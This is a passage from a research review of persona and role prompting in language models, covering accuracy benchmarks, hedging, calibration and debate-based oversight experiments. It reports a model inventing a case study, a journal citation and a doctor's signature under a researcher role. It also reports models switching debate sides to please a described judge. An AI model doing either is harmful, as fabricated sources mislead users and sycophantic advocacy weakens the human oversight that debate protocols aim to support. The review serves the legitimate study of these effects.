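*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports larger and more consistent losses. The researchers wrote each of twelve roles at three lengths, from about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician") to about 150. Eight roles were experts, and four described an attitude, such as that of a safety monitor. On the full MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest.

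Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks that another model grades from 1 to 10, and three collections of harmful requests. The table compares each model's default prompt with the role chosen to fit the task:

| Model | MMLU, default | MMLU, role | MT-Bench, default | MT-Bench, role | Harmful requests refused, default | Harmful requests refused, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
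| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that roles hurt tasks that depend on knowledge from pretraining and help tasks that depend on what models learn in post-training, such as format, tone and refusing harmful requests. They report that roles lowered MT-Bench scores in coding (by 0.65 points), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10), and raised them in five other categories, including extracting information from a text (0.65), science (0.60) and reasoning (0.40).

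The MT-Bench evidence is weak. Each category has only ten questions, and Qwen's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75 with reported margins of 0.58 and 1.0. Mistral got worse in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where a role should help. Hu and colleagues also divide the tasks loosely. Science questions depend on facts from pretraining, but they group them with the tasks that a role should help, because the role leads to a structured answer that the grading model scores higher.

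### Does a role divert the model from recalling facts?

Hu and colleagues suggest that the losses on MMLU may occur because a role prefix activates an instruction-following mode at the expense of factual recall.

Two of their results support it. Longer roles lowered MMLU accuracy more and raised refusals more. On one collection of jailbreaks, the long safety role raised the refusal rate by 17.7 percentage points and the shortest one by 8.9. Models that developers had tuned more heavily to follow system prompts also tended to lose more accuracy. Llama lost 22 percentage points, while Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4.

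But a long role also adds text, and Hu and colleagues did not test 150 tokens of neutral text as a control. They attribute the two R1 models' gains on MT-Bench mainly to the added length. A role also replaces the default system prompt. Removing that prompt without adding a role lowered Llama's score by 4.4 percentage points, a fifth of its total loss.

A bigger doubt is whether expert roles caused the losses. Hu and colleagues had no expert role for the social sciences or for MMLU's "other" subjects, so they used a description of a helpful assistant for both. Qwen's entire loss with matched roles came from those two groups. Its scores in science and the humanities, where it was given real expert roles, did not change. But Llama lost about 14 percentage points in each of science and the humanities, so the substitution can't explain every loss.

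Llama's score on the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had lost the relevant knowledge would score about 25%, but one that always picked the same letter could easily score a little lower. Hu and colleagues score the model by showing it five solved examples and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D, so a prompt that disrupts the format can change the score without changing the model's knowledge.

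Even random disturbance would lower accuracy. Suppose a role makes a model redraw a share $r$ of its answers at random from $k$ options. If its accuracy was $a$, the expected change is

$$\Delta = r\left(\frac{1}{k}-a\right),$$

which is negative for any model that does better than guessing. With $a=71.6\%$ and $k=4$, redrawing about 8% of the answers is enough to bring the score down to 68.0%.

The diversion hypothesis also doesn't easily explain Zheng and colleagues' results. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the same exam and found that it was insensitive to all 162 roles. Their roles were only a few words long, but Hu and colleagues report a loss even with five-token roles, so length alone doesn't explain why the results differ. A proper test would need to compare a role with neutral text of the same length, keep the default prompt in place, and score written answers as well as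 letter probabilities.

Hu and colleagues used their findings to build PRISM, a small trained add-on that imitates a role's effect only when a gate predicts that this will help. In Qwen, the gate opened for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of the harmful requests, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. Using roles selectively therefore looks practical, regardless of what causes the losses in accuracy.

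### Why roles lower scores more reliably than they raise them

Low-knowledge roles have clearer effects than expert roles. In Basil and colleagues' tests, the layperson, young child and toddler roles lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson roles lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the one model that the expert roles had helped.

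Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, found the same asymmetry on 100 school mathematics problems. They asked seven models to answer as a strong student and as a weak one. Models answering as the strong student always scored within 5.6 percentage points of their baseline. When the prompt described the weak student without a worked example, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 46.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.0% to 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 1.7 points, and o1 stayed at 99.0%.

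The most likely reason is that a prompt can make a model withhold an answer it knows but can't supply a fact it never learned. The default assistant already tries to answer correctly, so telling it to be an expert gives it little new to do. Random disturbance from the role prompt also lowers a good score, which would partly cancel any real benefit of an expert role and add to the harm of an ignorant one.

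Many of the low-knowledge prompts also come close to telling the model to make mistakes. Senthil Kumar and colleagues' weak-student prompt requires realistic errors, and Basil and colleagues' toddler prompt describes someone who "thinks the moon is made of cheese". In early tests, Senthil Kumar and colleagues tried a single sentence about below-average performance, and the outputs were identical to those for the strong student. This suggests that the errors come from following instructions rather than from taking on a character. The layperson prompt separates these explanations better because it mentions only a lack of special training, not errors.

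### Results on law questions

Few of these studies report results for law separately. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their 0.4-point effect of matching the role to the question's subject with a lawyer prompt, which does better than a doctor prompt on legal questions. One of Luz de Araujo and colleagues' 27 tasks consists of 1,101 law questions, while Basil and colleagues pool law with engineering and chemistry. MMLU's law subjects are part of its humanities category, where Hu and colleagues' humanities scholar prompt left Qwen's accuracy at 63.6%, lowered Mistral's by 0.2 percentage points and lowered Llama's from 65.1% to 50.6%. None of this suggests that telling a model it is a lawyer makes its legal answers more accurate.

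*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the admission test for American law schools. One prompt just asked for the answer. Another described an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method: identify the premises and conclusion, rule out each wrong answer, then confirm the choice. A third allowed only a single letter as the response. On 1,037 questions, no model's overall accuracy differed significantly across the three prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the plain question and 98.6% with the instructor prompt.

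This experiment can't isolate the effect of the role, because the effects of a harmful role and a helpful method could cancel out. Most of the models also scored above 97%, so they could hardly improve. The two small models scored 56.7% and 63.2%, so they could improve much more. The instructor prompt changed their scores by +1.2 and -1.5 percentage points, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a modest effect. The LSAT requires no legal training, so it tests reasoning and reading more than legal knowledge.

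### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

A multiple-choice score records only which option the model picked. "B, though the precedents conflict" and "B, without any doubt" get the same mark, and a grader that compares the probabilities of the answer letters doesn't use any generated text. Roles could therefore change how much a model hedges or which rhetorical tactics it uses without changing its accuracy.

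For example, o1's answers were 99% correct as either student, yet a grading model rated the contrast between the two students' reasoning at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, based on features such as confidence and hesitation. On open-ended questions, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) finds that expert roles make answers seem more expert but less readable and direct, with only small differences in overall quality.

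## Role prompts and the detail, hedging and unsupported claims in open-ended answers

Ji and colleagues give the closest look at how a role changes the amount of detail in a model's open-ended answers, which claims it hedges and whether it cites anything. They tested eight models on pairs of real requests, written with and without a role. With the role, most of the models gave deeper and more complete answers, but most also added more details that had no basis in the prompt, and all eight became worse at following explicit rules.

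### Building and scoring the pairs

The requests come from ShareGPT90K and WildChat, two collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Ji and colleagues added the same one to three rules to both versions of each request. The rules are ones a program can check, such as a ban on commas, a fixed number of sentences or a set closing phrase. The instruction-following score is the share of prompts whose response obeys every rule.

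Qwen3.5 397B then played the user and continued each conversation, usually to five turns. It received the role's name in both conditions, so its follow-up questions may have hinted at the role in the role-free conversations. That would make the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it is.

The same Qwen model scored the responses, although it was also one of the eight models under test. Three of its scores, each from 1 to 5, matter most here:

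- Expert depth measures whether a response goes beyond a generic explanation, for instance by weighing trade-offs or noticing edge cases.
- Procedural completeness measures whether a plan, table or program has all the parts that someone would need to use it.
- Non-fabrication falls when a response contains unsupported specificity, so a lower score means more unsupported details.

The table gives the change in each score when the role is added.

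| Model | Expert depth | Procedural completeness | Non-fabrication | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 | −24.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | −0.08 | −27.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | 0.00 | −27.1 points |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 | −28.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 | −20.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −17.0 points |
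| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 | −29.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −30.1 points |

### Depth and unsupported specificity

Depth rose by nearly a full point in all four Qwen models and by about half as much in GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Llama's small gain could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth and lost some completeness. A ceiling effect can't explain Claude's lack of gain in depth, because it scored almost the same without a role (3.26) as Gemini and the largest Qwen model, which both improved.

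Non-fabrication scores fell in six of the eight models, significantly in five. They didn't change in Qwen3.5 35B and rose slightly in GPT-5.4. The changes were small on a five-point scale. For six of the models, Ji and colleagues also had the judge compare the two responses directly. The response with the role won 22% to 36% of the comparisons on non-fabrication and 66% to 76% on depth. So the direction is more consistent than it appears from the averages, though direct comparison may magnify trivial differences. For example, Llama's responses with a role won 66% of the comparisons on depth, though their average gain was only 0.05.

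Because Qwen was judging its own family, other models rescored 200 pairs that Qwen3.5 397B had written. All four judges rated the responses with the role as deeper and more complete, but Claude Opus 4.8 found a gain in depth of only 0.05. With the role, non-fabrication scores fell by 0.16 from GPT-5.4 and 0.20 from Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 0.02 from Qwen. The small changes in the table may therefore partly reflect a lenient judge.

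The judges disagreed about whether roles make claims about the subject more accurate. Qwen and Gemini scored these claims slightly higher in answers written with a role, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored them slightly lower. The tests covered about 1,300 real requests, but it is still unclear whether a role makes an open-ended answer more accurate.

Three people also scored 100 pairs of responses without knowing which came from a role prompt. Their depth scores correlated closely with the judge's (0.84 to 0.89). The correlation was weaker for non-fabrication (0.55 to 0.62), mainly because it is hard to decide whether the prompt supports a detail well enough.

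### What the unsupported details look like

Ji and colleagues hand-sorted 321 failures to avoid fabrication. Unsupported statistics accounted for 32.7%, and named entities such as people and organisations for 25.2%. The rest included technical resources, studies and web addresses. The researchers call this pattern "authoritative specificity", meaning that the details that make an answer sound expert are also the ones that need a source.

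All 321 failures come from Qwen3.5 397B answering with a role, and they affected 7.3% of those responses. There is no matching sample of failures without a role, so the percentages can't show that roles lead to failures involving statistics more than to, say, invented citations. They still indicate what a user of this model should check.

In the most extreme example, a user asked for a professional medical case study of a named woman with hip and back problems, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. When given the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, including the angles of her hip sockets. In a later turn it added a journal article by "Smith" and "Doe" and the approval signature of a named doctor. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 5.0, and the non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 to 2.6.

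A refusal contains no statistics or citations, so it gets a perfect score for non-fabrication. Some of the drop in this score when a model is given a role may therefore come from tasks that it would otherwise have declined.

Unsupported details also accumulate over a conversation. In the Qwen models, non-fabrication fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first and second turns, and it hadn't recovered by the fifth. This is partly because Ji and colleagues score each turn together with everything before it, so a statistic invented in the first turn still counts against the model in the last.

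### The data scientist example

One user asked for a framework, with Python code, to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The two versions of the prompt differ by four words, "as a data scientist". Both require exactly eight sentences and a set closing phrase.

Without the role, the model described a standard pipeline that would train a random forest (a common type of classifier) to predict the risk of sepsis, then simulate interventions such as early antibiotics. Nearly the same text would fit any other disease.

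With the role, the model addressed problems specific to the task. Septic patients are rare in the data, so it proposed SMOTE, a technique that creates synthetic examples of them. It added a method called SHAP to show clinicians why the system flagged a patient. It also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can cause dangerous swelling in an injured brain, and it recommended different treatment for spinal injuries. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

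A data scientist wouldn't necessarily have the medical knowledge behind the advice about fluids. The role seems to have prompted a more thorough attempt at the whole task, as well as supplying one profession's methods. The model was the same both times, so it could presumably have given this advice without the role. A high depth score doesn't establish that the advice is correct, and a clinician would need to check it.

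### How much of the change comes from length

Answers written with a role are longer, and a longer answer has more room for expert detail and for invented statistics. To separate the effects, Ji and colleagues first kept only the pairs whose lengths were within about 20% of each other. They then used a regression, which amounts to fitting

$$\Delta_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\frac{L_i^{\text{role}}}{L_i^{\text{none}}}+\varepsilon_i,$$

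where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in score for pair $i$, the two $L_i$ are the lengths of the responses, and $\beta_0$ is the difference to expect between responses of equal length.

For the four Qwen models together, the gain in depth shrank from 0.97 to 0.46 in the matched pairs and 0.36 in the regression. The gain in completeness shrank from 0.69 to 0.23 and 0.21. Both gains remained significant. The fall in non-fabrication shrank from 0.06 before the adjustment to 0.01 after it, which is indistinguishable from zero.

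A role can still increase the number of unsupported claims in an answer by making the answer longer. Suppose a model makes one unsupported claim per 400 words, with or without a role. If the role lengthens its answer from 400 words to 800, the user has two such claims to check instead of one. Ji and colleagues accordingly treat the role as having its effect through length.

Setting a word limit may not keep the extra depth while avoiding the extra claims, because models break length limits more often when they have a role. The length analysis of non-fabrication also covers only the Qwen models, so it is unclear whether the drops in Gemini, Claude and Llama have the same cause.

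### Why roles might interfere with explicit rules

Responses followed instructions less often when the prompt assigned a role, and length explains almost none of this loss. The odds that a response obeyed a given rule were 0.124 times as high with a role as without a role, and 0.127 times as high after adjusting for length. A program checked whether responses obeyed the rules, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

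Losses were largest on rules that apply throughout the text, such as required or forbidden words, and smaller on rules about titles and section labels. For example, one user wanted a regular expression (a search pattern) to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, and an added rule banned commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern, which contained no commas. As an "analyst", it introduced itself, explained the pattern and noted that the pattern avoided commas as instructed, but used four commas in the surrounding prose.

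This result fits poorly with the suggestion by Hu and colleagues that a role activates an instruction-following mode. Such a mode should help a model obey a ban on commas, or at least not make it worse at doing so. The loss makes more sense if the role brings habits that conflict with the rules, such as explaining one's work to a client.

A loss of 17 to 30 percentage points is surprisingly large for a cue that can be as short as four words. Ji and colleagues only compared prompts that had a role to prompts that had none. Also testing prompts with an unrelated phrase of the same length would show how much of the loss depends on the role itself.

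### Register and perspective

Models seem to reproduce how a professional talks more readily than how one thinks. Ji and colleagues scored responses with a role from 0 to 100 for register (tone, genre and terminology) and for perspective (the experience, values and priorities of that particular role). GPT-5.4 scored 91 for register and 68 for perspective, and Llama 3.3 scored 76 and 47. Qwen3.5 397B had a smaller gap, at 93 and 80, but all eight models scored higher for register than for perspective.

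The register scores are unreliable, however. On register, the human raters' scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.37 to 0.48, and the raters also agreed poorly with each other. The researchers therefore use these scores for description only. The low perspective scores are more reliable, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 between the human raters and the judge. They suggest that "answer as a lawyer" may produce legal vocabulary without a lawyer's sense of which risk matters most.

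### More cautious or more assertive?

Ji and colleagues describe answers to role prompts as more concrete and assertive, while *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* describes them as more cautious. The latter study covers 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered every question in four conditions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition they came from.

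| Condition | Expertise depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Short role, such as "You are an expert economist" | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, chosen by text similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Detailed role, chosen by a model from a shortlist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancel out in the average score. Detailed roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain (4.40 against 4.38, with the role chosen from a shortlist), but lower on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 against 4.44). On law questions, the model did best with no role.

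Neither study counted hedges, so the conflicting claims about caution and assertiveness rest on impressions. The claim about caution comes from reading the answers, which often contained extra caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. The claim about assertiveness comes from a description of unsupported details. The conflict has several possible explanations.

Domain probably explains some of the extra hedging. About three quarters of the 1,140 questions ask for advice, and a doctor's or psychologist's advice normally includes warnings. Many requests in the paired comparison are for things like code or documents, where there is less to warn about. But *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* also reports extra hedging on questions that only ask for an explanation, so domain can't explain all of it.

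Both studies found that role prompts make answers longer. A longer answer can contain both more caveats and more bold claims, so length alone doesn't show whether a role makes answers more hedged or bolder. The number of hedges per answer could rise even if the share of hedged sentences fell.

The difference in measures seems the best explanation, because an answer can be cautious and still make specific claims without support. For example, the invented sentence "Studies suggest that around 30% of such patients may relapse" reads as cautious because it contains two hedges and an approximate figure. If the prompt gives no basis for the 30%, the sentence also contains an unsupported statistic.

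The wording of the roles may matter too. The 38 detailed prompts were written to encourage the terminology and communication style of each profession, whereas Ji and colleagues used roles that users had come up with. In the table, the safety score rose with the detailed roles but not with the short one. Some of the extra caution may therefore come from the model following detailed instructions rather than from the word "economist" or "cardiologist".

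### How much models hedge without a role

Any effect of a role on hedging starts from a low baseline. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in one that left out who or what it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" People then labelled the wording of the answers.

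The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, ranging from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4 31B. They also hedged 11.1% of their correct answers, so a hedge was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Given one wrong and one correct answer at random, a reader judging by the wording would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even when a question left out its subject and the models had to guess what it meant, they hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers.

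The true rate of hedging may be somewhat higher. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements, although many lists of hedges include both. Their system prompt also asked for concise answers, which leaves less room for qualifications. The raters agreed only moderately on these labels at first (a kappa of 0.50), but reached perfect agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

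*Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites research by Ulmer and colleagues, who also found that models hedge little and prioritize decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than model persuaders.

### Stating who the user is

Sadi and colleagues varied the user's identity instead of the model's. They asked 50 harmless medical questions, either with no introduction or after claiming to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words for the anonymous user, 259 for the patient and 268 for both the physician and the researcher. Whether the user stated an identity therefore affected the length more than which identity they stated.

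If answers get longer whenever the prompt includes a sentence about identity, some of the extra length that came with a role in the paired comparison may have little to do with expertise. A control with an irrelevant role would help settle this.

On a separate set of 50 safety-related questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, the models included a safety warning in 90.8% of answers to the anonymous user, 99.2% of those to patients, 94.4% of those to physicians and 89.6% of those to researchers. Claiming expertise therefore didn't clearly reduce the warnings. The patient's introduction mentions a new prescription, which may justify a warning by itself. A safety warning is also different from a hedge, since "Never mix bleach and ammonia" expresses no uncertainty.

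The user's tone may also affect how models talk about uncertainty. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user sounded anxious or the situation was more severe.

### Stated confidence and calibration under a role

Few studies directly measure hedging or confidence under different roles. None of the three below tests a lawyer role, and all three measure numbers, such as a stated confidence or an internal probability, rather than the wording of open-ended answers.

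The most direct comparison of experts and laypeople is by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on science questions, ten at a time. The models answered as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and in a separate prompt estimated how many of the ten questions such a person would get right. The score for each role is

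$$(\text{confidence}_{\text{role}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{role}})-(\text{confidence}_{\text{self}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{self}}),$$

so a positive value means that the model was more overconfident about the role than about itself. All three models scored above zero for the expert and below zero for the layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

The prompts make it harder to tell from this result whether an expert role inflates the model's confidence. The prompt for answers reads "You are a" followed by the role, but the prompt for confidence estimates describes a third person, "A", who is an expert or a layman in the subject, and asks how many questions A can answer. A high estimate for a real expert is reasonable, because an expert may well know more than the model. GPT-4o got only about 41% of the hardest physics questions in the study right. The formula compares the estimate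 with the model's own accuracy, so the model could judge a human expert correctly and still appear overconfident.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used prompts that gave the model itself a race, gender and age. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores for every group, while GPT-4o's estimates were more balanced. Giving a model a demographic identity can therefore change its stated confidence, but the experiment did not test professions.

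Telling a model to be confident or cautious may have little effect on the confidence it states. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) compared "You are a confident GPT" with "You are a cautious GPT" and found minimal differences. In its tests without these roles, most confidence values were already between 80% and 100%, so the confident prompt could not have raised them much, but the cautious prompt could have lowered them substantially. The models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may respond more strongly.

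Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. They sorted answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

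which is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size $|B_m|$ of each group out of $n$ answers. The confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so the result says nothing about its wording.

Five medical models decided whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. On 1,466 cases of suspected stroke, giving the models the role of emergency physician or nurse improved accuracy and calibration by up to about 20 percentage points. On 201 routine cases, the same roles lowered accuracy by about 10 points and made calibration worse. The roles would produce this pattern if they made the models send more patients of every kind to the emergency department, because that is the right choice more often for suspected strokes than for routine cases.

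Abdullahi and colleagues also compared "bold" and "cautious" emergency physician roles. One 72-billion-parameter model chose emergency care slightly more often in the cautious role (72% of cases) than in the bold one (69%). Two of the other models chose it more often in the bold role. "Cautious" could mean protecting the patient or avoiding a drastic step, and the models may have interpreted it differently.

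## Debate and consultancy experiments that vary who chooses the side

A role prompt lets a model give whatever answer it thinks is right, but in most debate and consultancy prompts the experimenter also assigns the answer it must defend. A change in the model's text might then come from the debate or consultancy framing, or from having to defend the assigned answer. To separate the two effects, researchers can let the model choose its side, or keep only the runs in which it argued for the answer it thought was right.

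### How judges fare when a model argues for its own answer

Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. On some, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. On others, such as mathematics and logic problems, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strength judged.

When sides were assigned, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but not always more accurate than when they worked alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy may therefore be partly due to judges doing poorly in consultancies.

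The open versions reuse the runs in which the assigned answer matched Gemini's direct answer. Those direct answers were right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. In the open consultancies, judges were about as likely to side with a consultant who was wrong as with one who was right. In the open debates, they sided with Gemini's direct answer less often, which lowered their accuracy slightly when that answer was right and raised it a lot when it was wrong.

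The pattern fits Khan's objection to *Open consultancy*, that non-experts need to compare two arguments to tell truth from lies. But it doesn't refute Roger's proposal, which depends on training the consultant to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues only prompted their consultant. The model's developers had trained it for honesty, among other qualities, but not to convince a judge in consultancies.

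### Does the 50/50 assignment make consultancy look weak?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites Roger's objection that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Kenton and colleagues also think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, for the same reason.

A formula shows how much the assignment matters. Let $c$ be the share of consultancies in which the consultant defends the right answer, $g$ the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and $w$ the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is

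$$A=c\,g+(1-c)(1-w).$$

A hypothetical judge who agrees with the consultant 80% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong, has an accuracy of 50% when the consultant is assigned the correct side half the time. If the consultant instead argues for its own answer and is right 84% of the time, the same judge's accuracy rises to about 70% (0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 20%), even though the judge is no better at spotting errors.

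Debates got no such boost in this design, because the open debates were almost the same set of transcripts as the assigned ones. Open consultancy therefore did well on overall accuracy, beating open debate on the questions with an article and doing about as well or better on the other questions.

The fair comparison depends on its purpose. Letting the consultant choose is better for getting as many correct verdicts as possible, but $w$ is the better measure of whether the judge would catch a mistake, and debate did much better on it.

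Assigning a side might also change how well the model argues. Judges did about equally well in open consultancies, where the model chose its answer, and in assigned ones when the model defended the right answer, but they did worse in open consultancies when it defended a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. But a model may also argue better for an answer it rates as correct, or honesty training may weaken its case for an answer it rates as false. Separating these explanations would require holding the question fixed and varying only whether the model rates the answer it argues for as correct.

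### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does not assign sides. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is an open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The tasks are 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. The judge always sees the whole problem.

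The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most of the solutions are correct.

The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

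| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

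Debate helped three of the five pairs, mainly by making judges better at recognising wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the criticism instead of testing whether it was true. For example, if the critic wrote that a program fails on an empty list, such a judge would note the concern and then decide whom to believe, without tracing what the program does with an empty list.

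The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the judges had little to gain from them. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge. Because the study had only five pairs, and both problems occurred in the same two, it can't show which problem matters more. It could also have missed gains of up to 3 to 5 points in the pairs where debate seemed to have no effect.

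Debate's lead over consultancy depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The original programming prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace an example before deciding. Removing these and two similar instructions raised the Qwen3.5 35B judge's score from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancies, but only from 0.833 to 0.847 after debates. This cut debate's lead by about half, to 7.3 points. The instructions had apparently led the judge to reject correct solutions when it heard only from the proposer. With the original prompt and a stronger judge, Qwen3.5 122B, the lead was only 3.3 points.

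Advocacy did little to raise scores in either format. Under the original prompt, the 35B judge scored 0.661 when it saw only the solution and 0.692 when it also read the proposer's defence. Adding a second consultant with its own solution did not reliably improve the score. Nearly all of the gain from debate came from the critic's opening stance, and the later speeches added nothing measurable.

Debate can therefore help even when nobody has to defend a falsehood, so forced advocacy can't be the only reason it outperforms consultancy. But a critic who may agree works more like a second reviewer than a debater. Researchers would need to run the same critic with and without an order to disagree to measure the order's effect.

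### Choosing a side when no answer is correct

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, let models choose which side to argue. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a student cheating in an exam and has to decide whether to ignore it. The student has had a hard time and must pass to move up a class.

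Before any debate, the researchers measured what they call the models' prior beliefs. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash every question five times and counted each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145 questions. A "belief" here is only a stable answer, and the researchers call their method of measuring it relatively weak.

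Each model was then asked which side it wanted to defend. The prompt described the model as an expert debater or consultant whose goal was to convince the judge. One version also described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. For a model that put duty above retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice.

The models rarely departed from their beliefs without a description of the judge, but all four switched sides substantially more often when given one. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

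Describing a judge who leaned the other way changed which side a model took, which supports the view that models respond to inferred incentives. Prompts without a judge description hardly changed the side, even though they contained the word "debate" or "consultancy", an expert role and the goal of convincing someone.

Carro and colleagues call the switching sycophancy. The label is a little harsh, since a model that has to persuade a vindictive judge is following its task when it picks the side the judge will like. The switch doesn't show that the model's belief has changed. And because these questions have no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether a model would also abandon a true answer, such as Rome, to please the judge.

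### Why better-rated arguments lost more often

The four models then debated one another in every pairing, with each debater giving three speeches of about 200 words. They also acted as consultants. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. In the simultaneous debates, where debaters write without seeing each other's latest speech, every model argued both sides of every question.

Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess. The ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ of two debaters predict how often the first will win:

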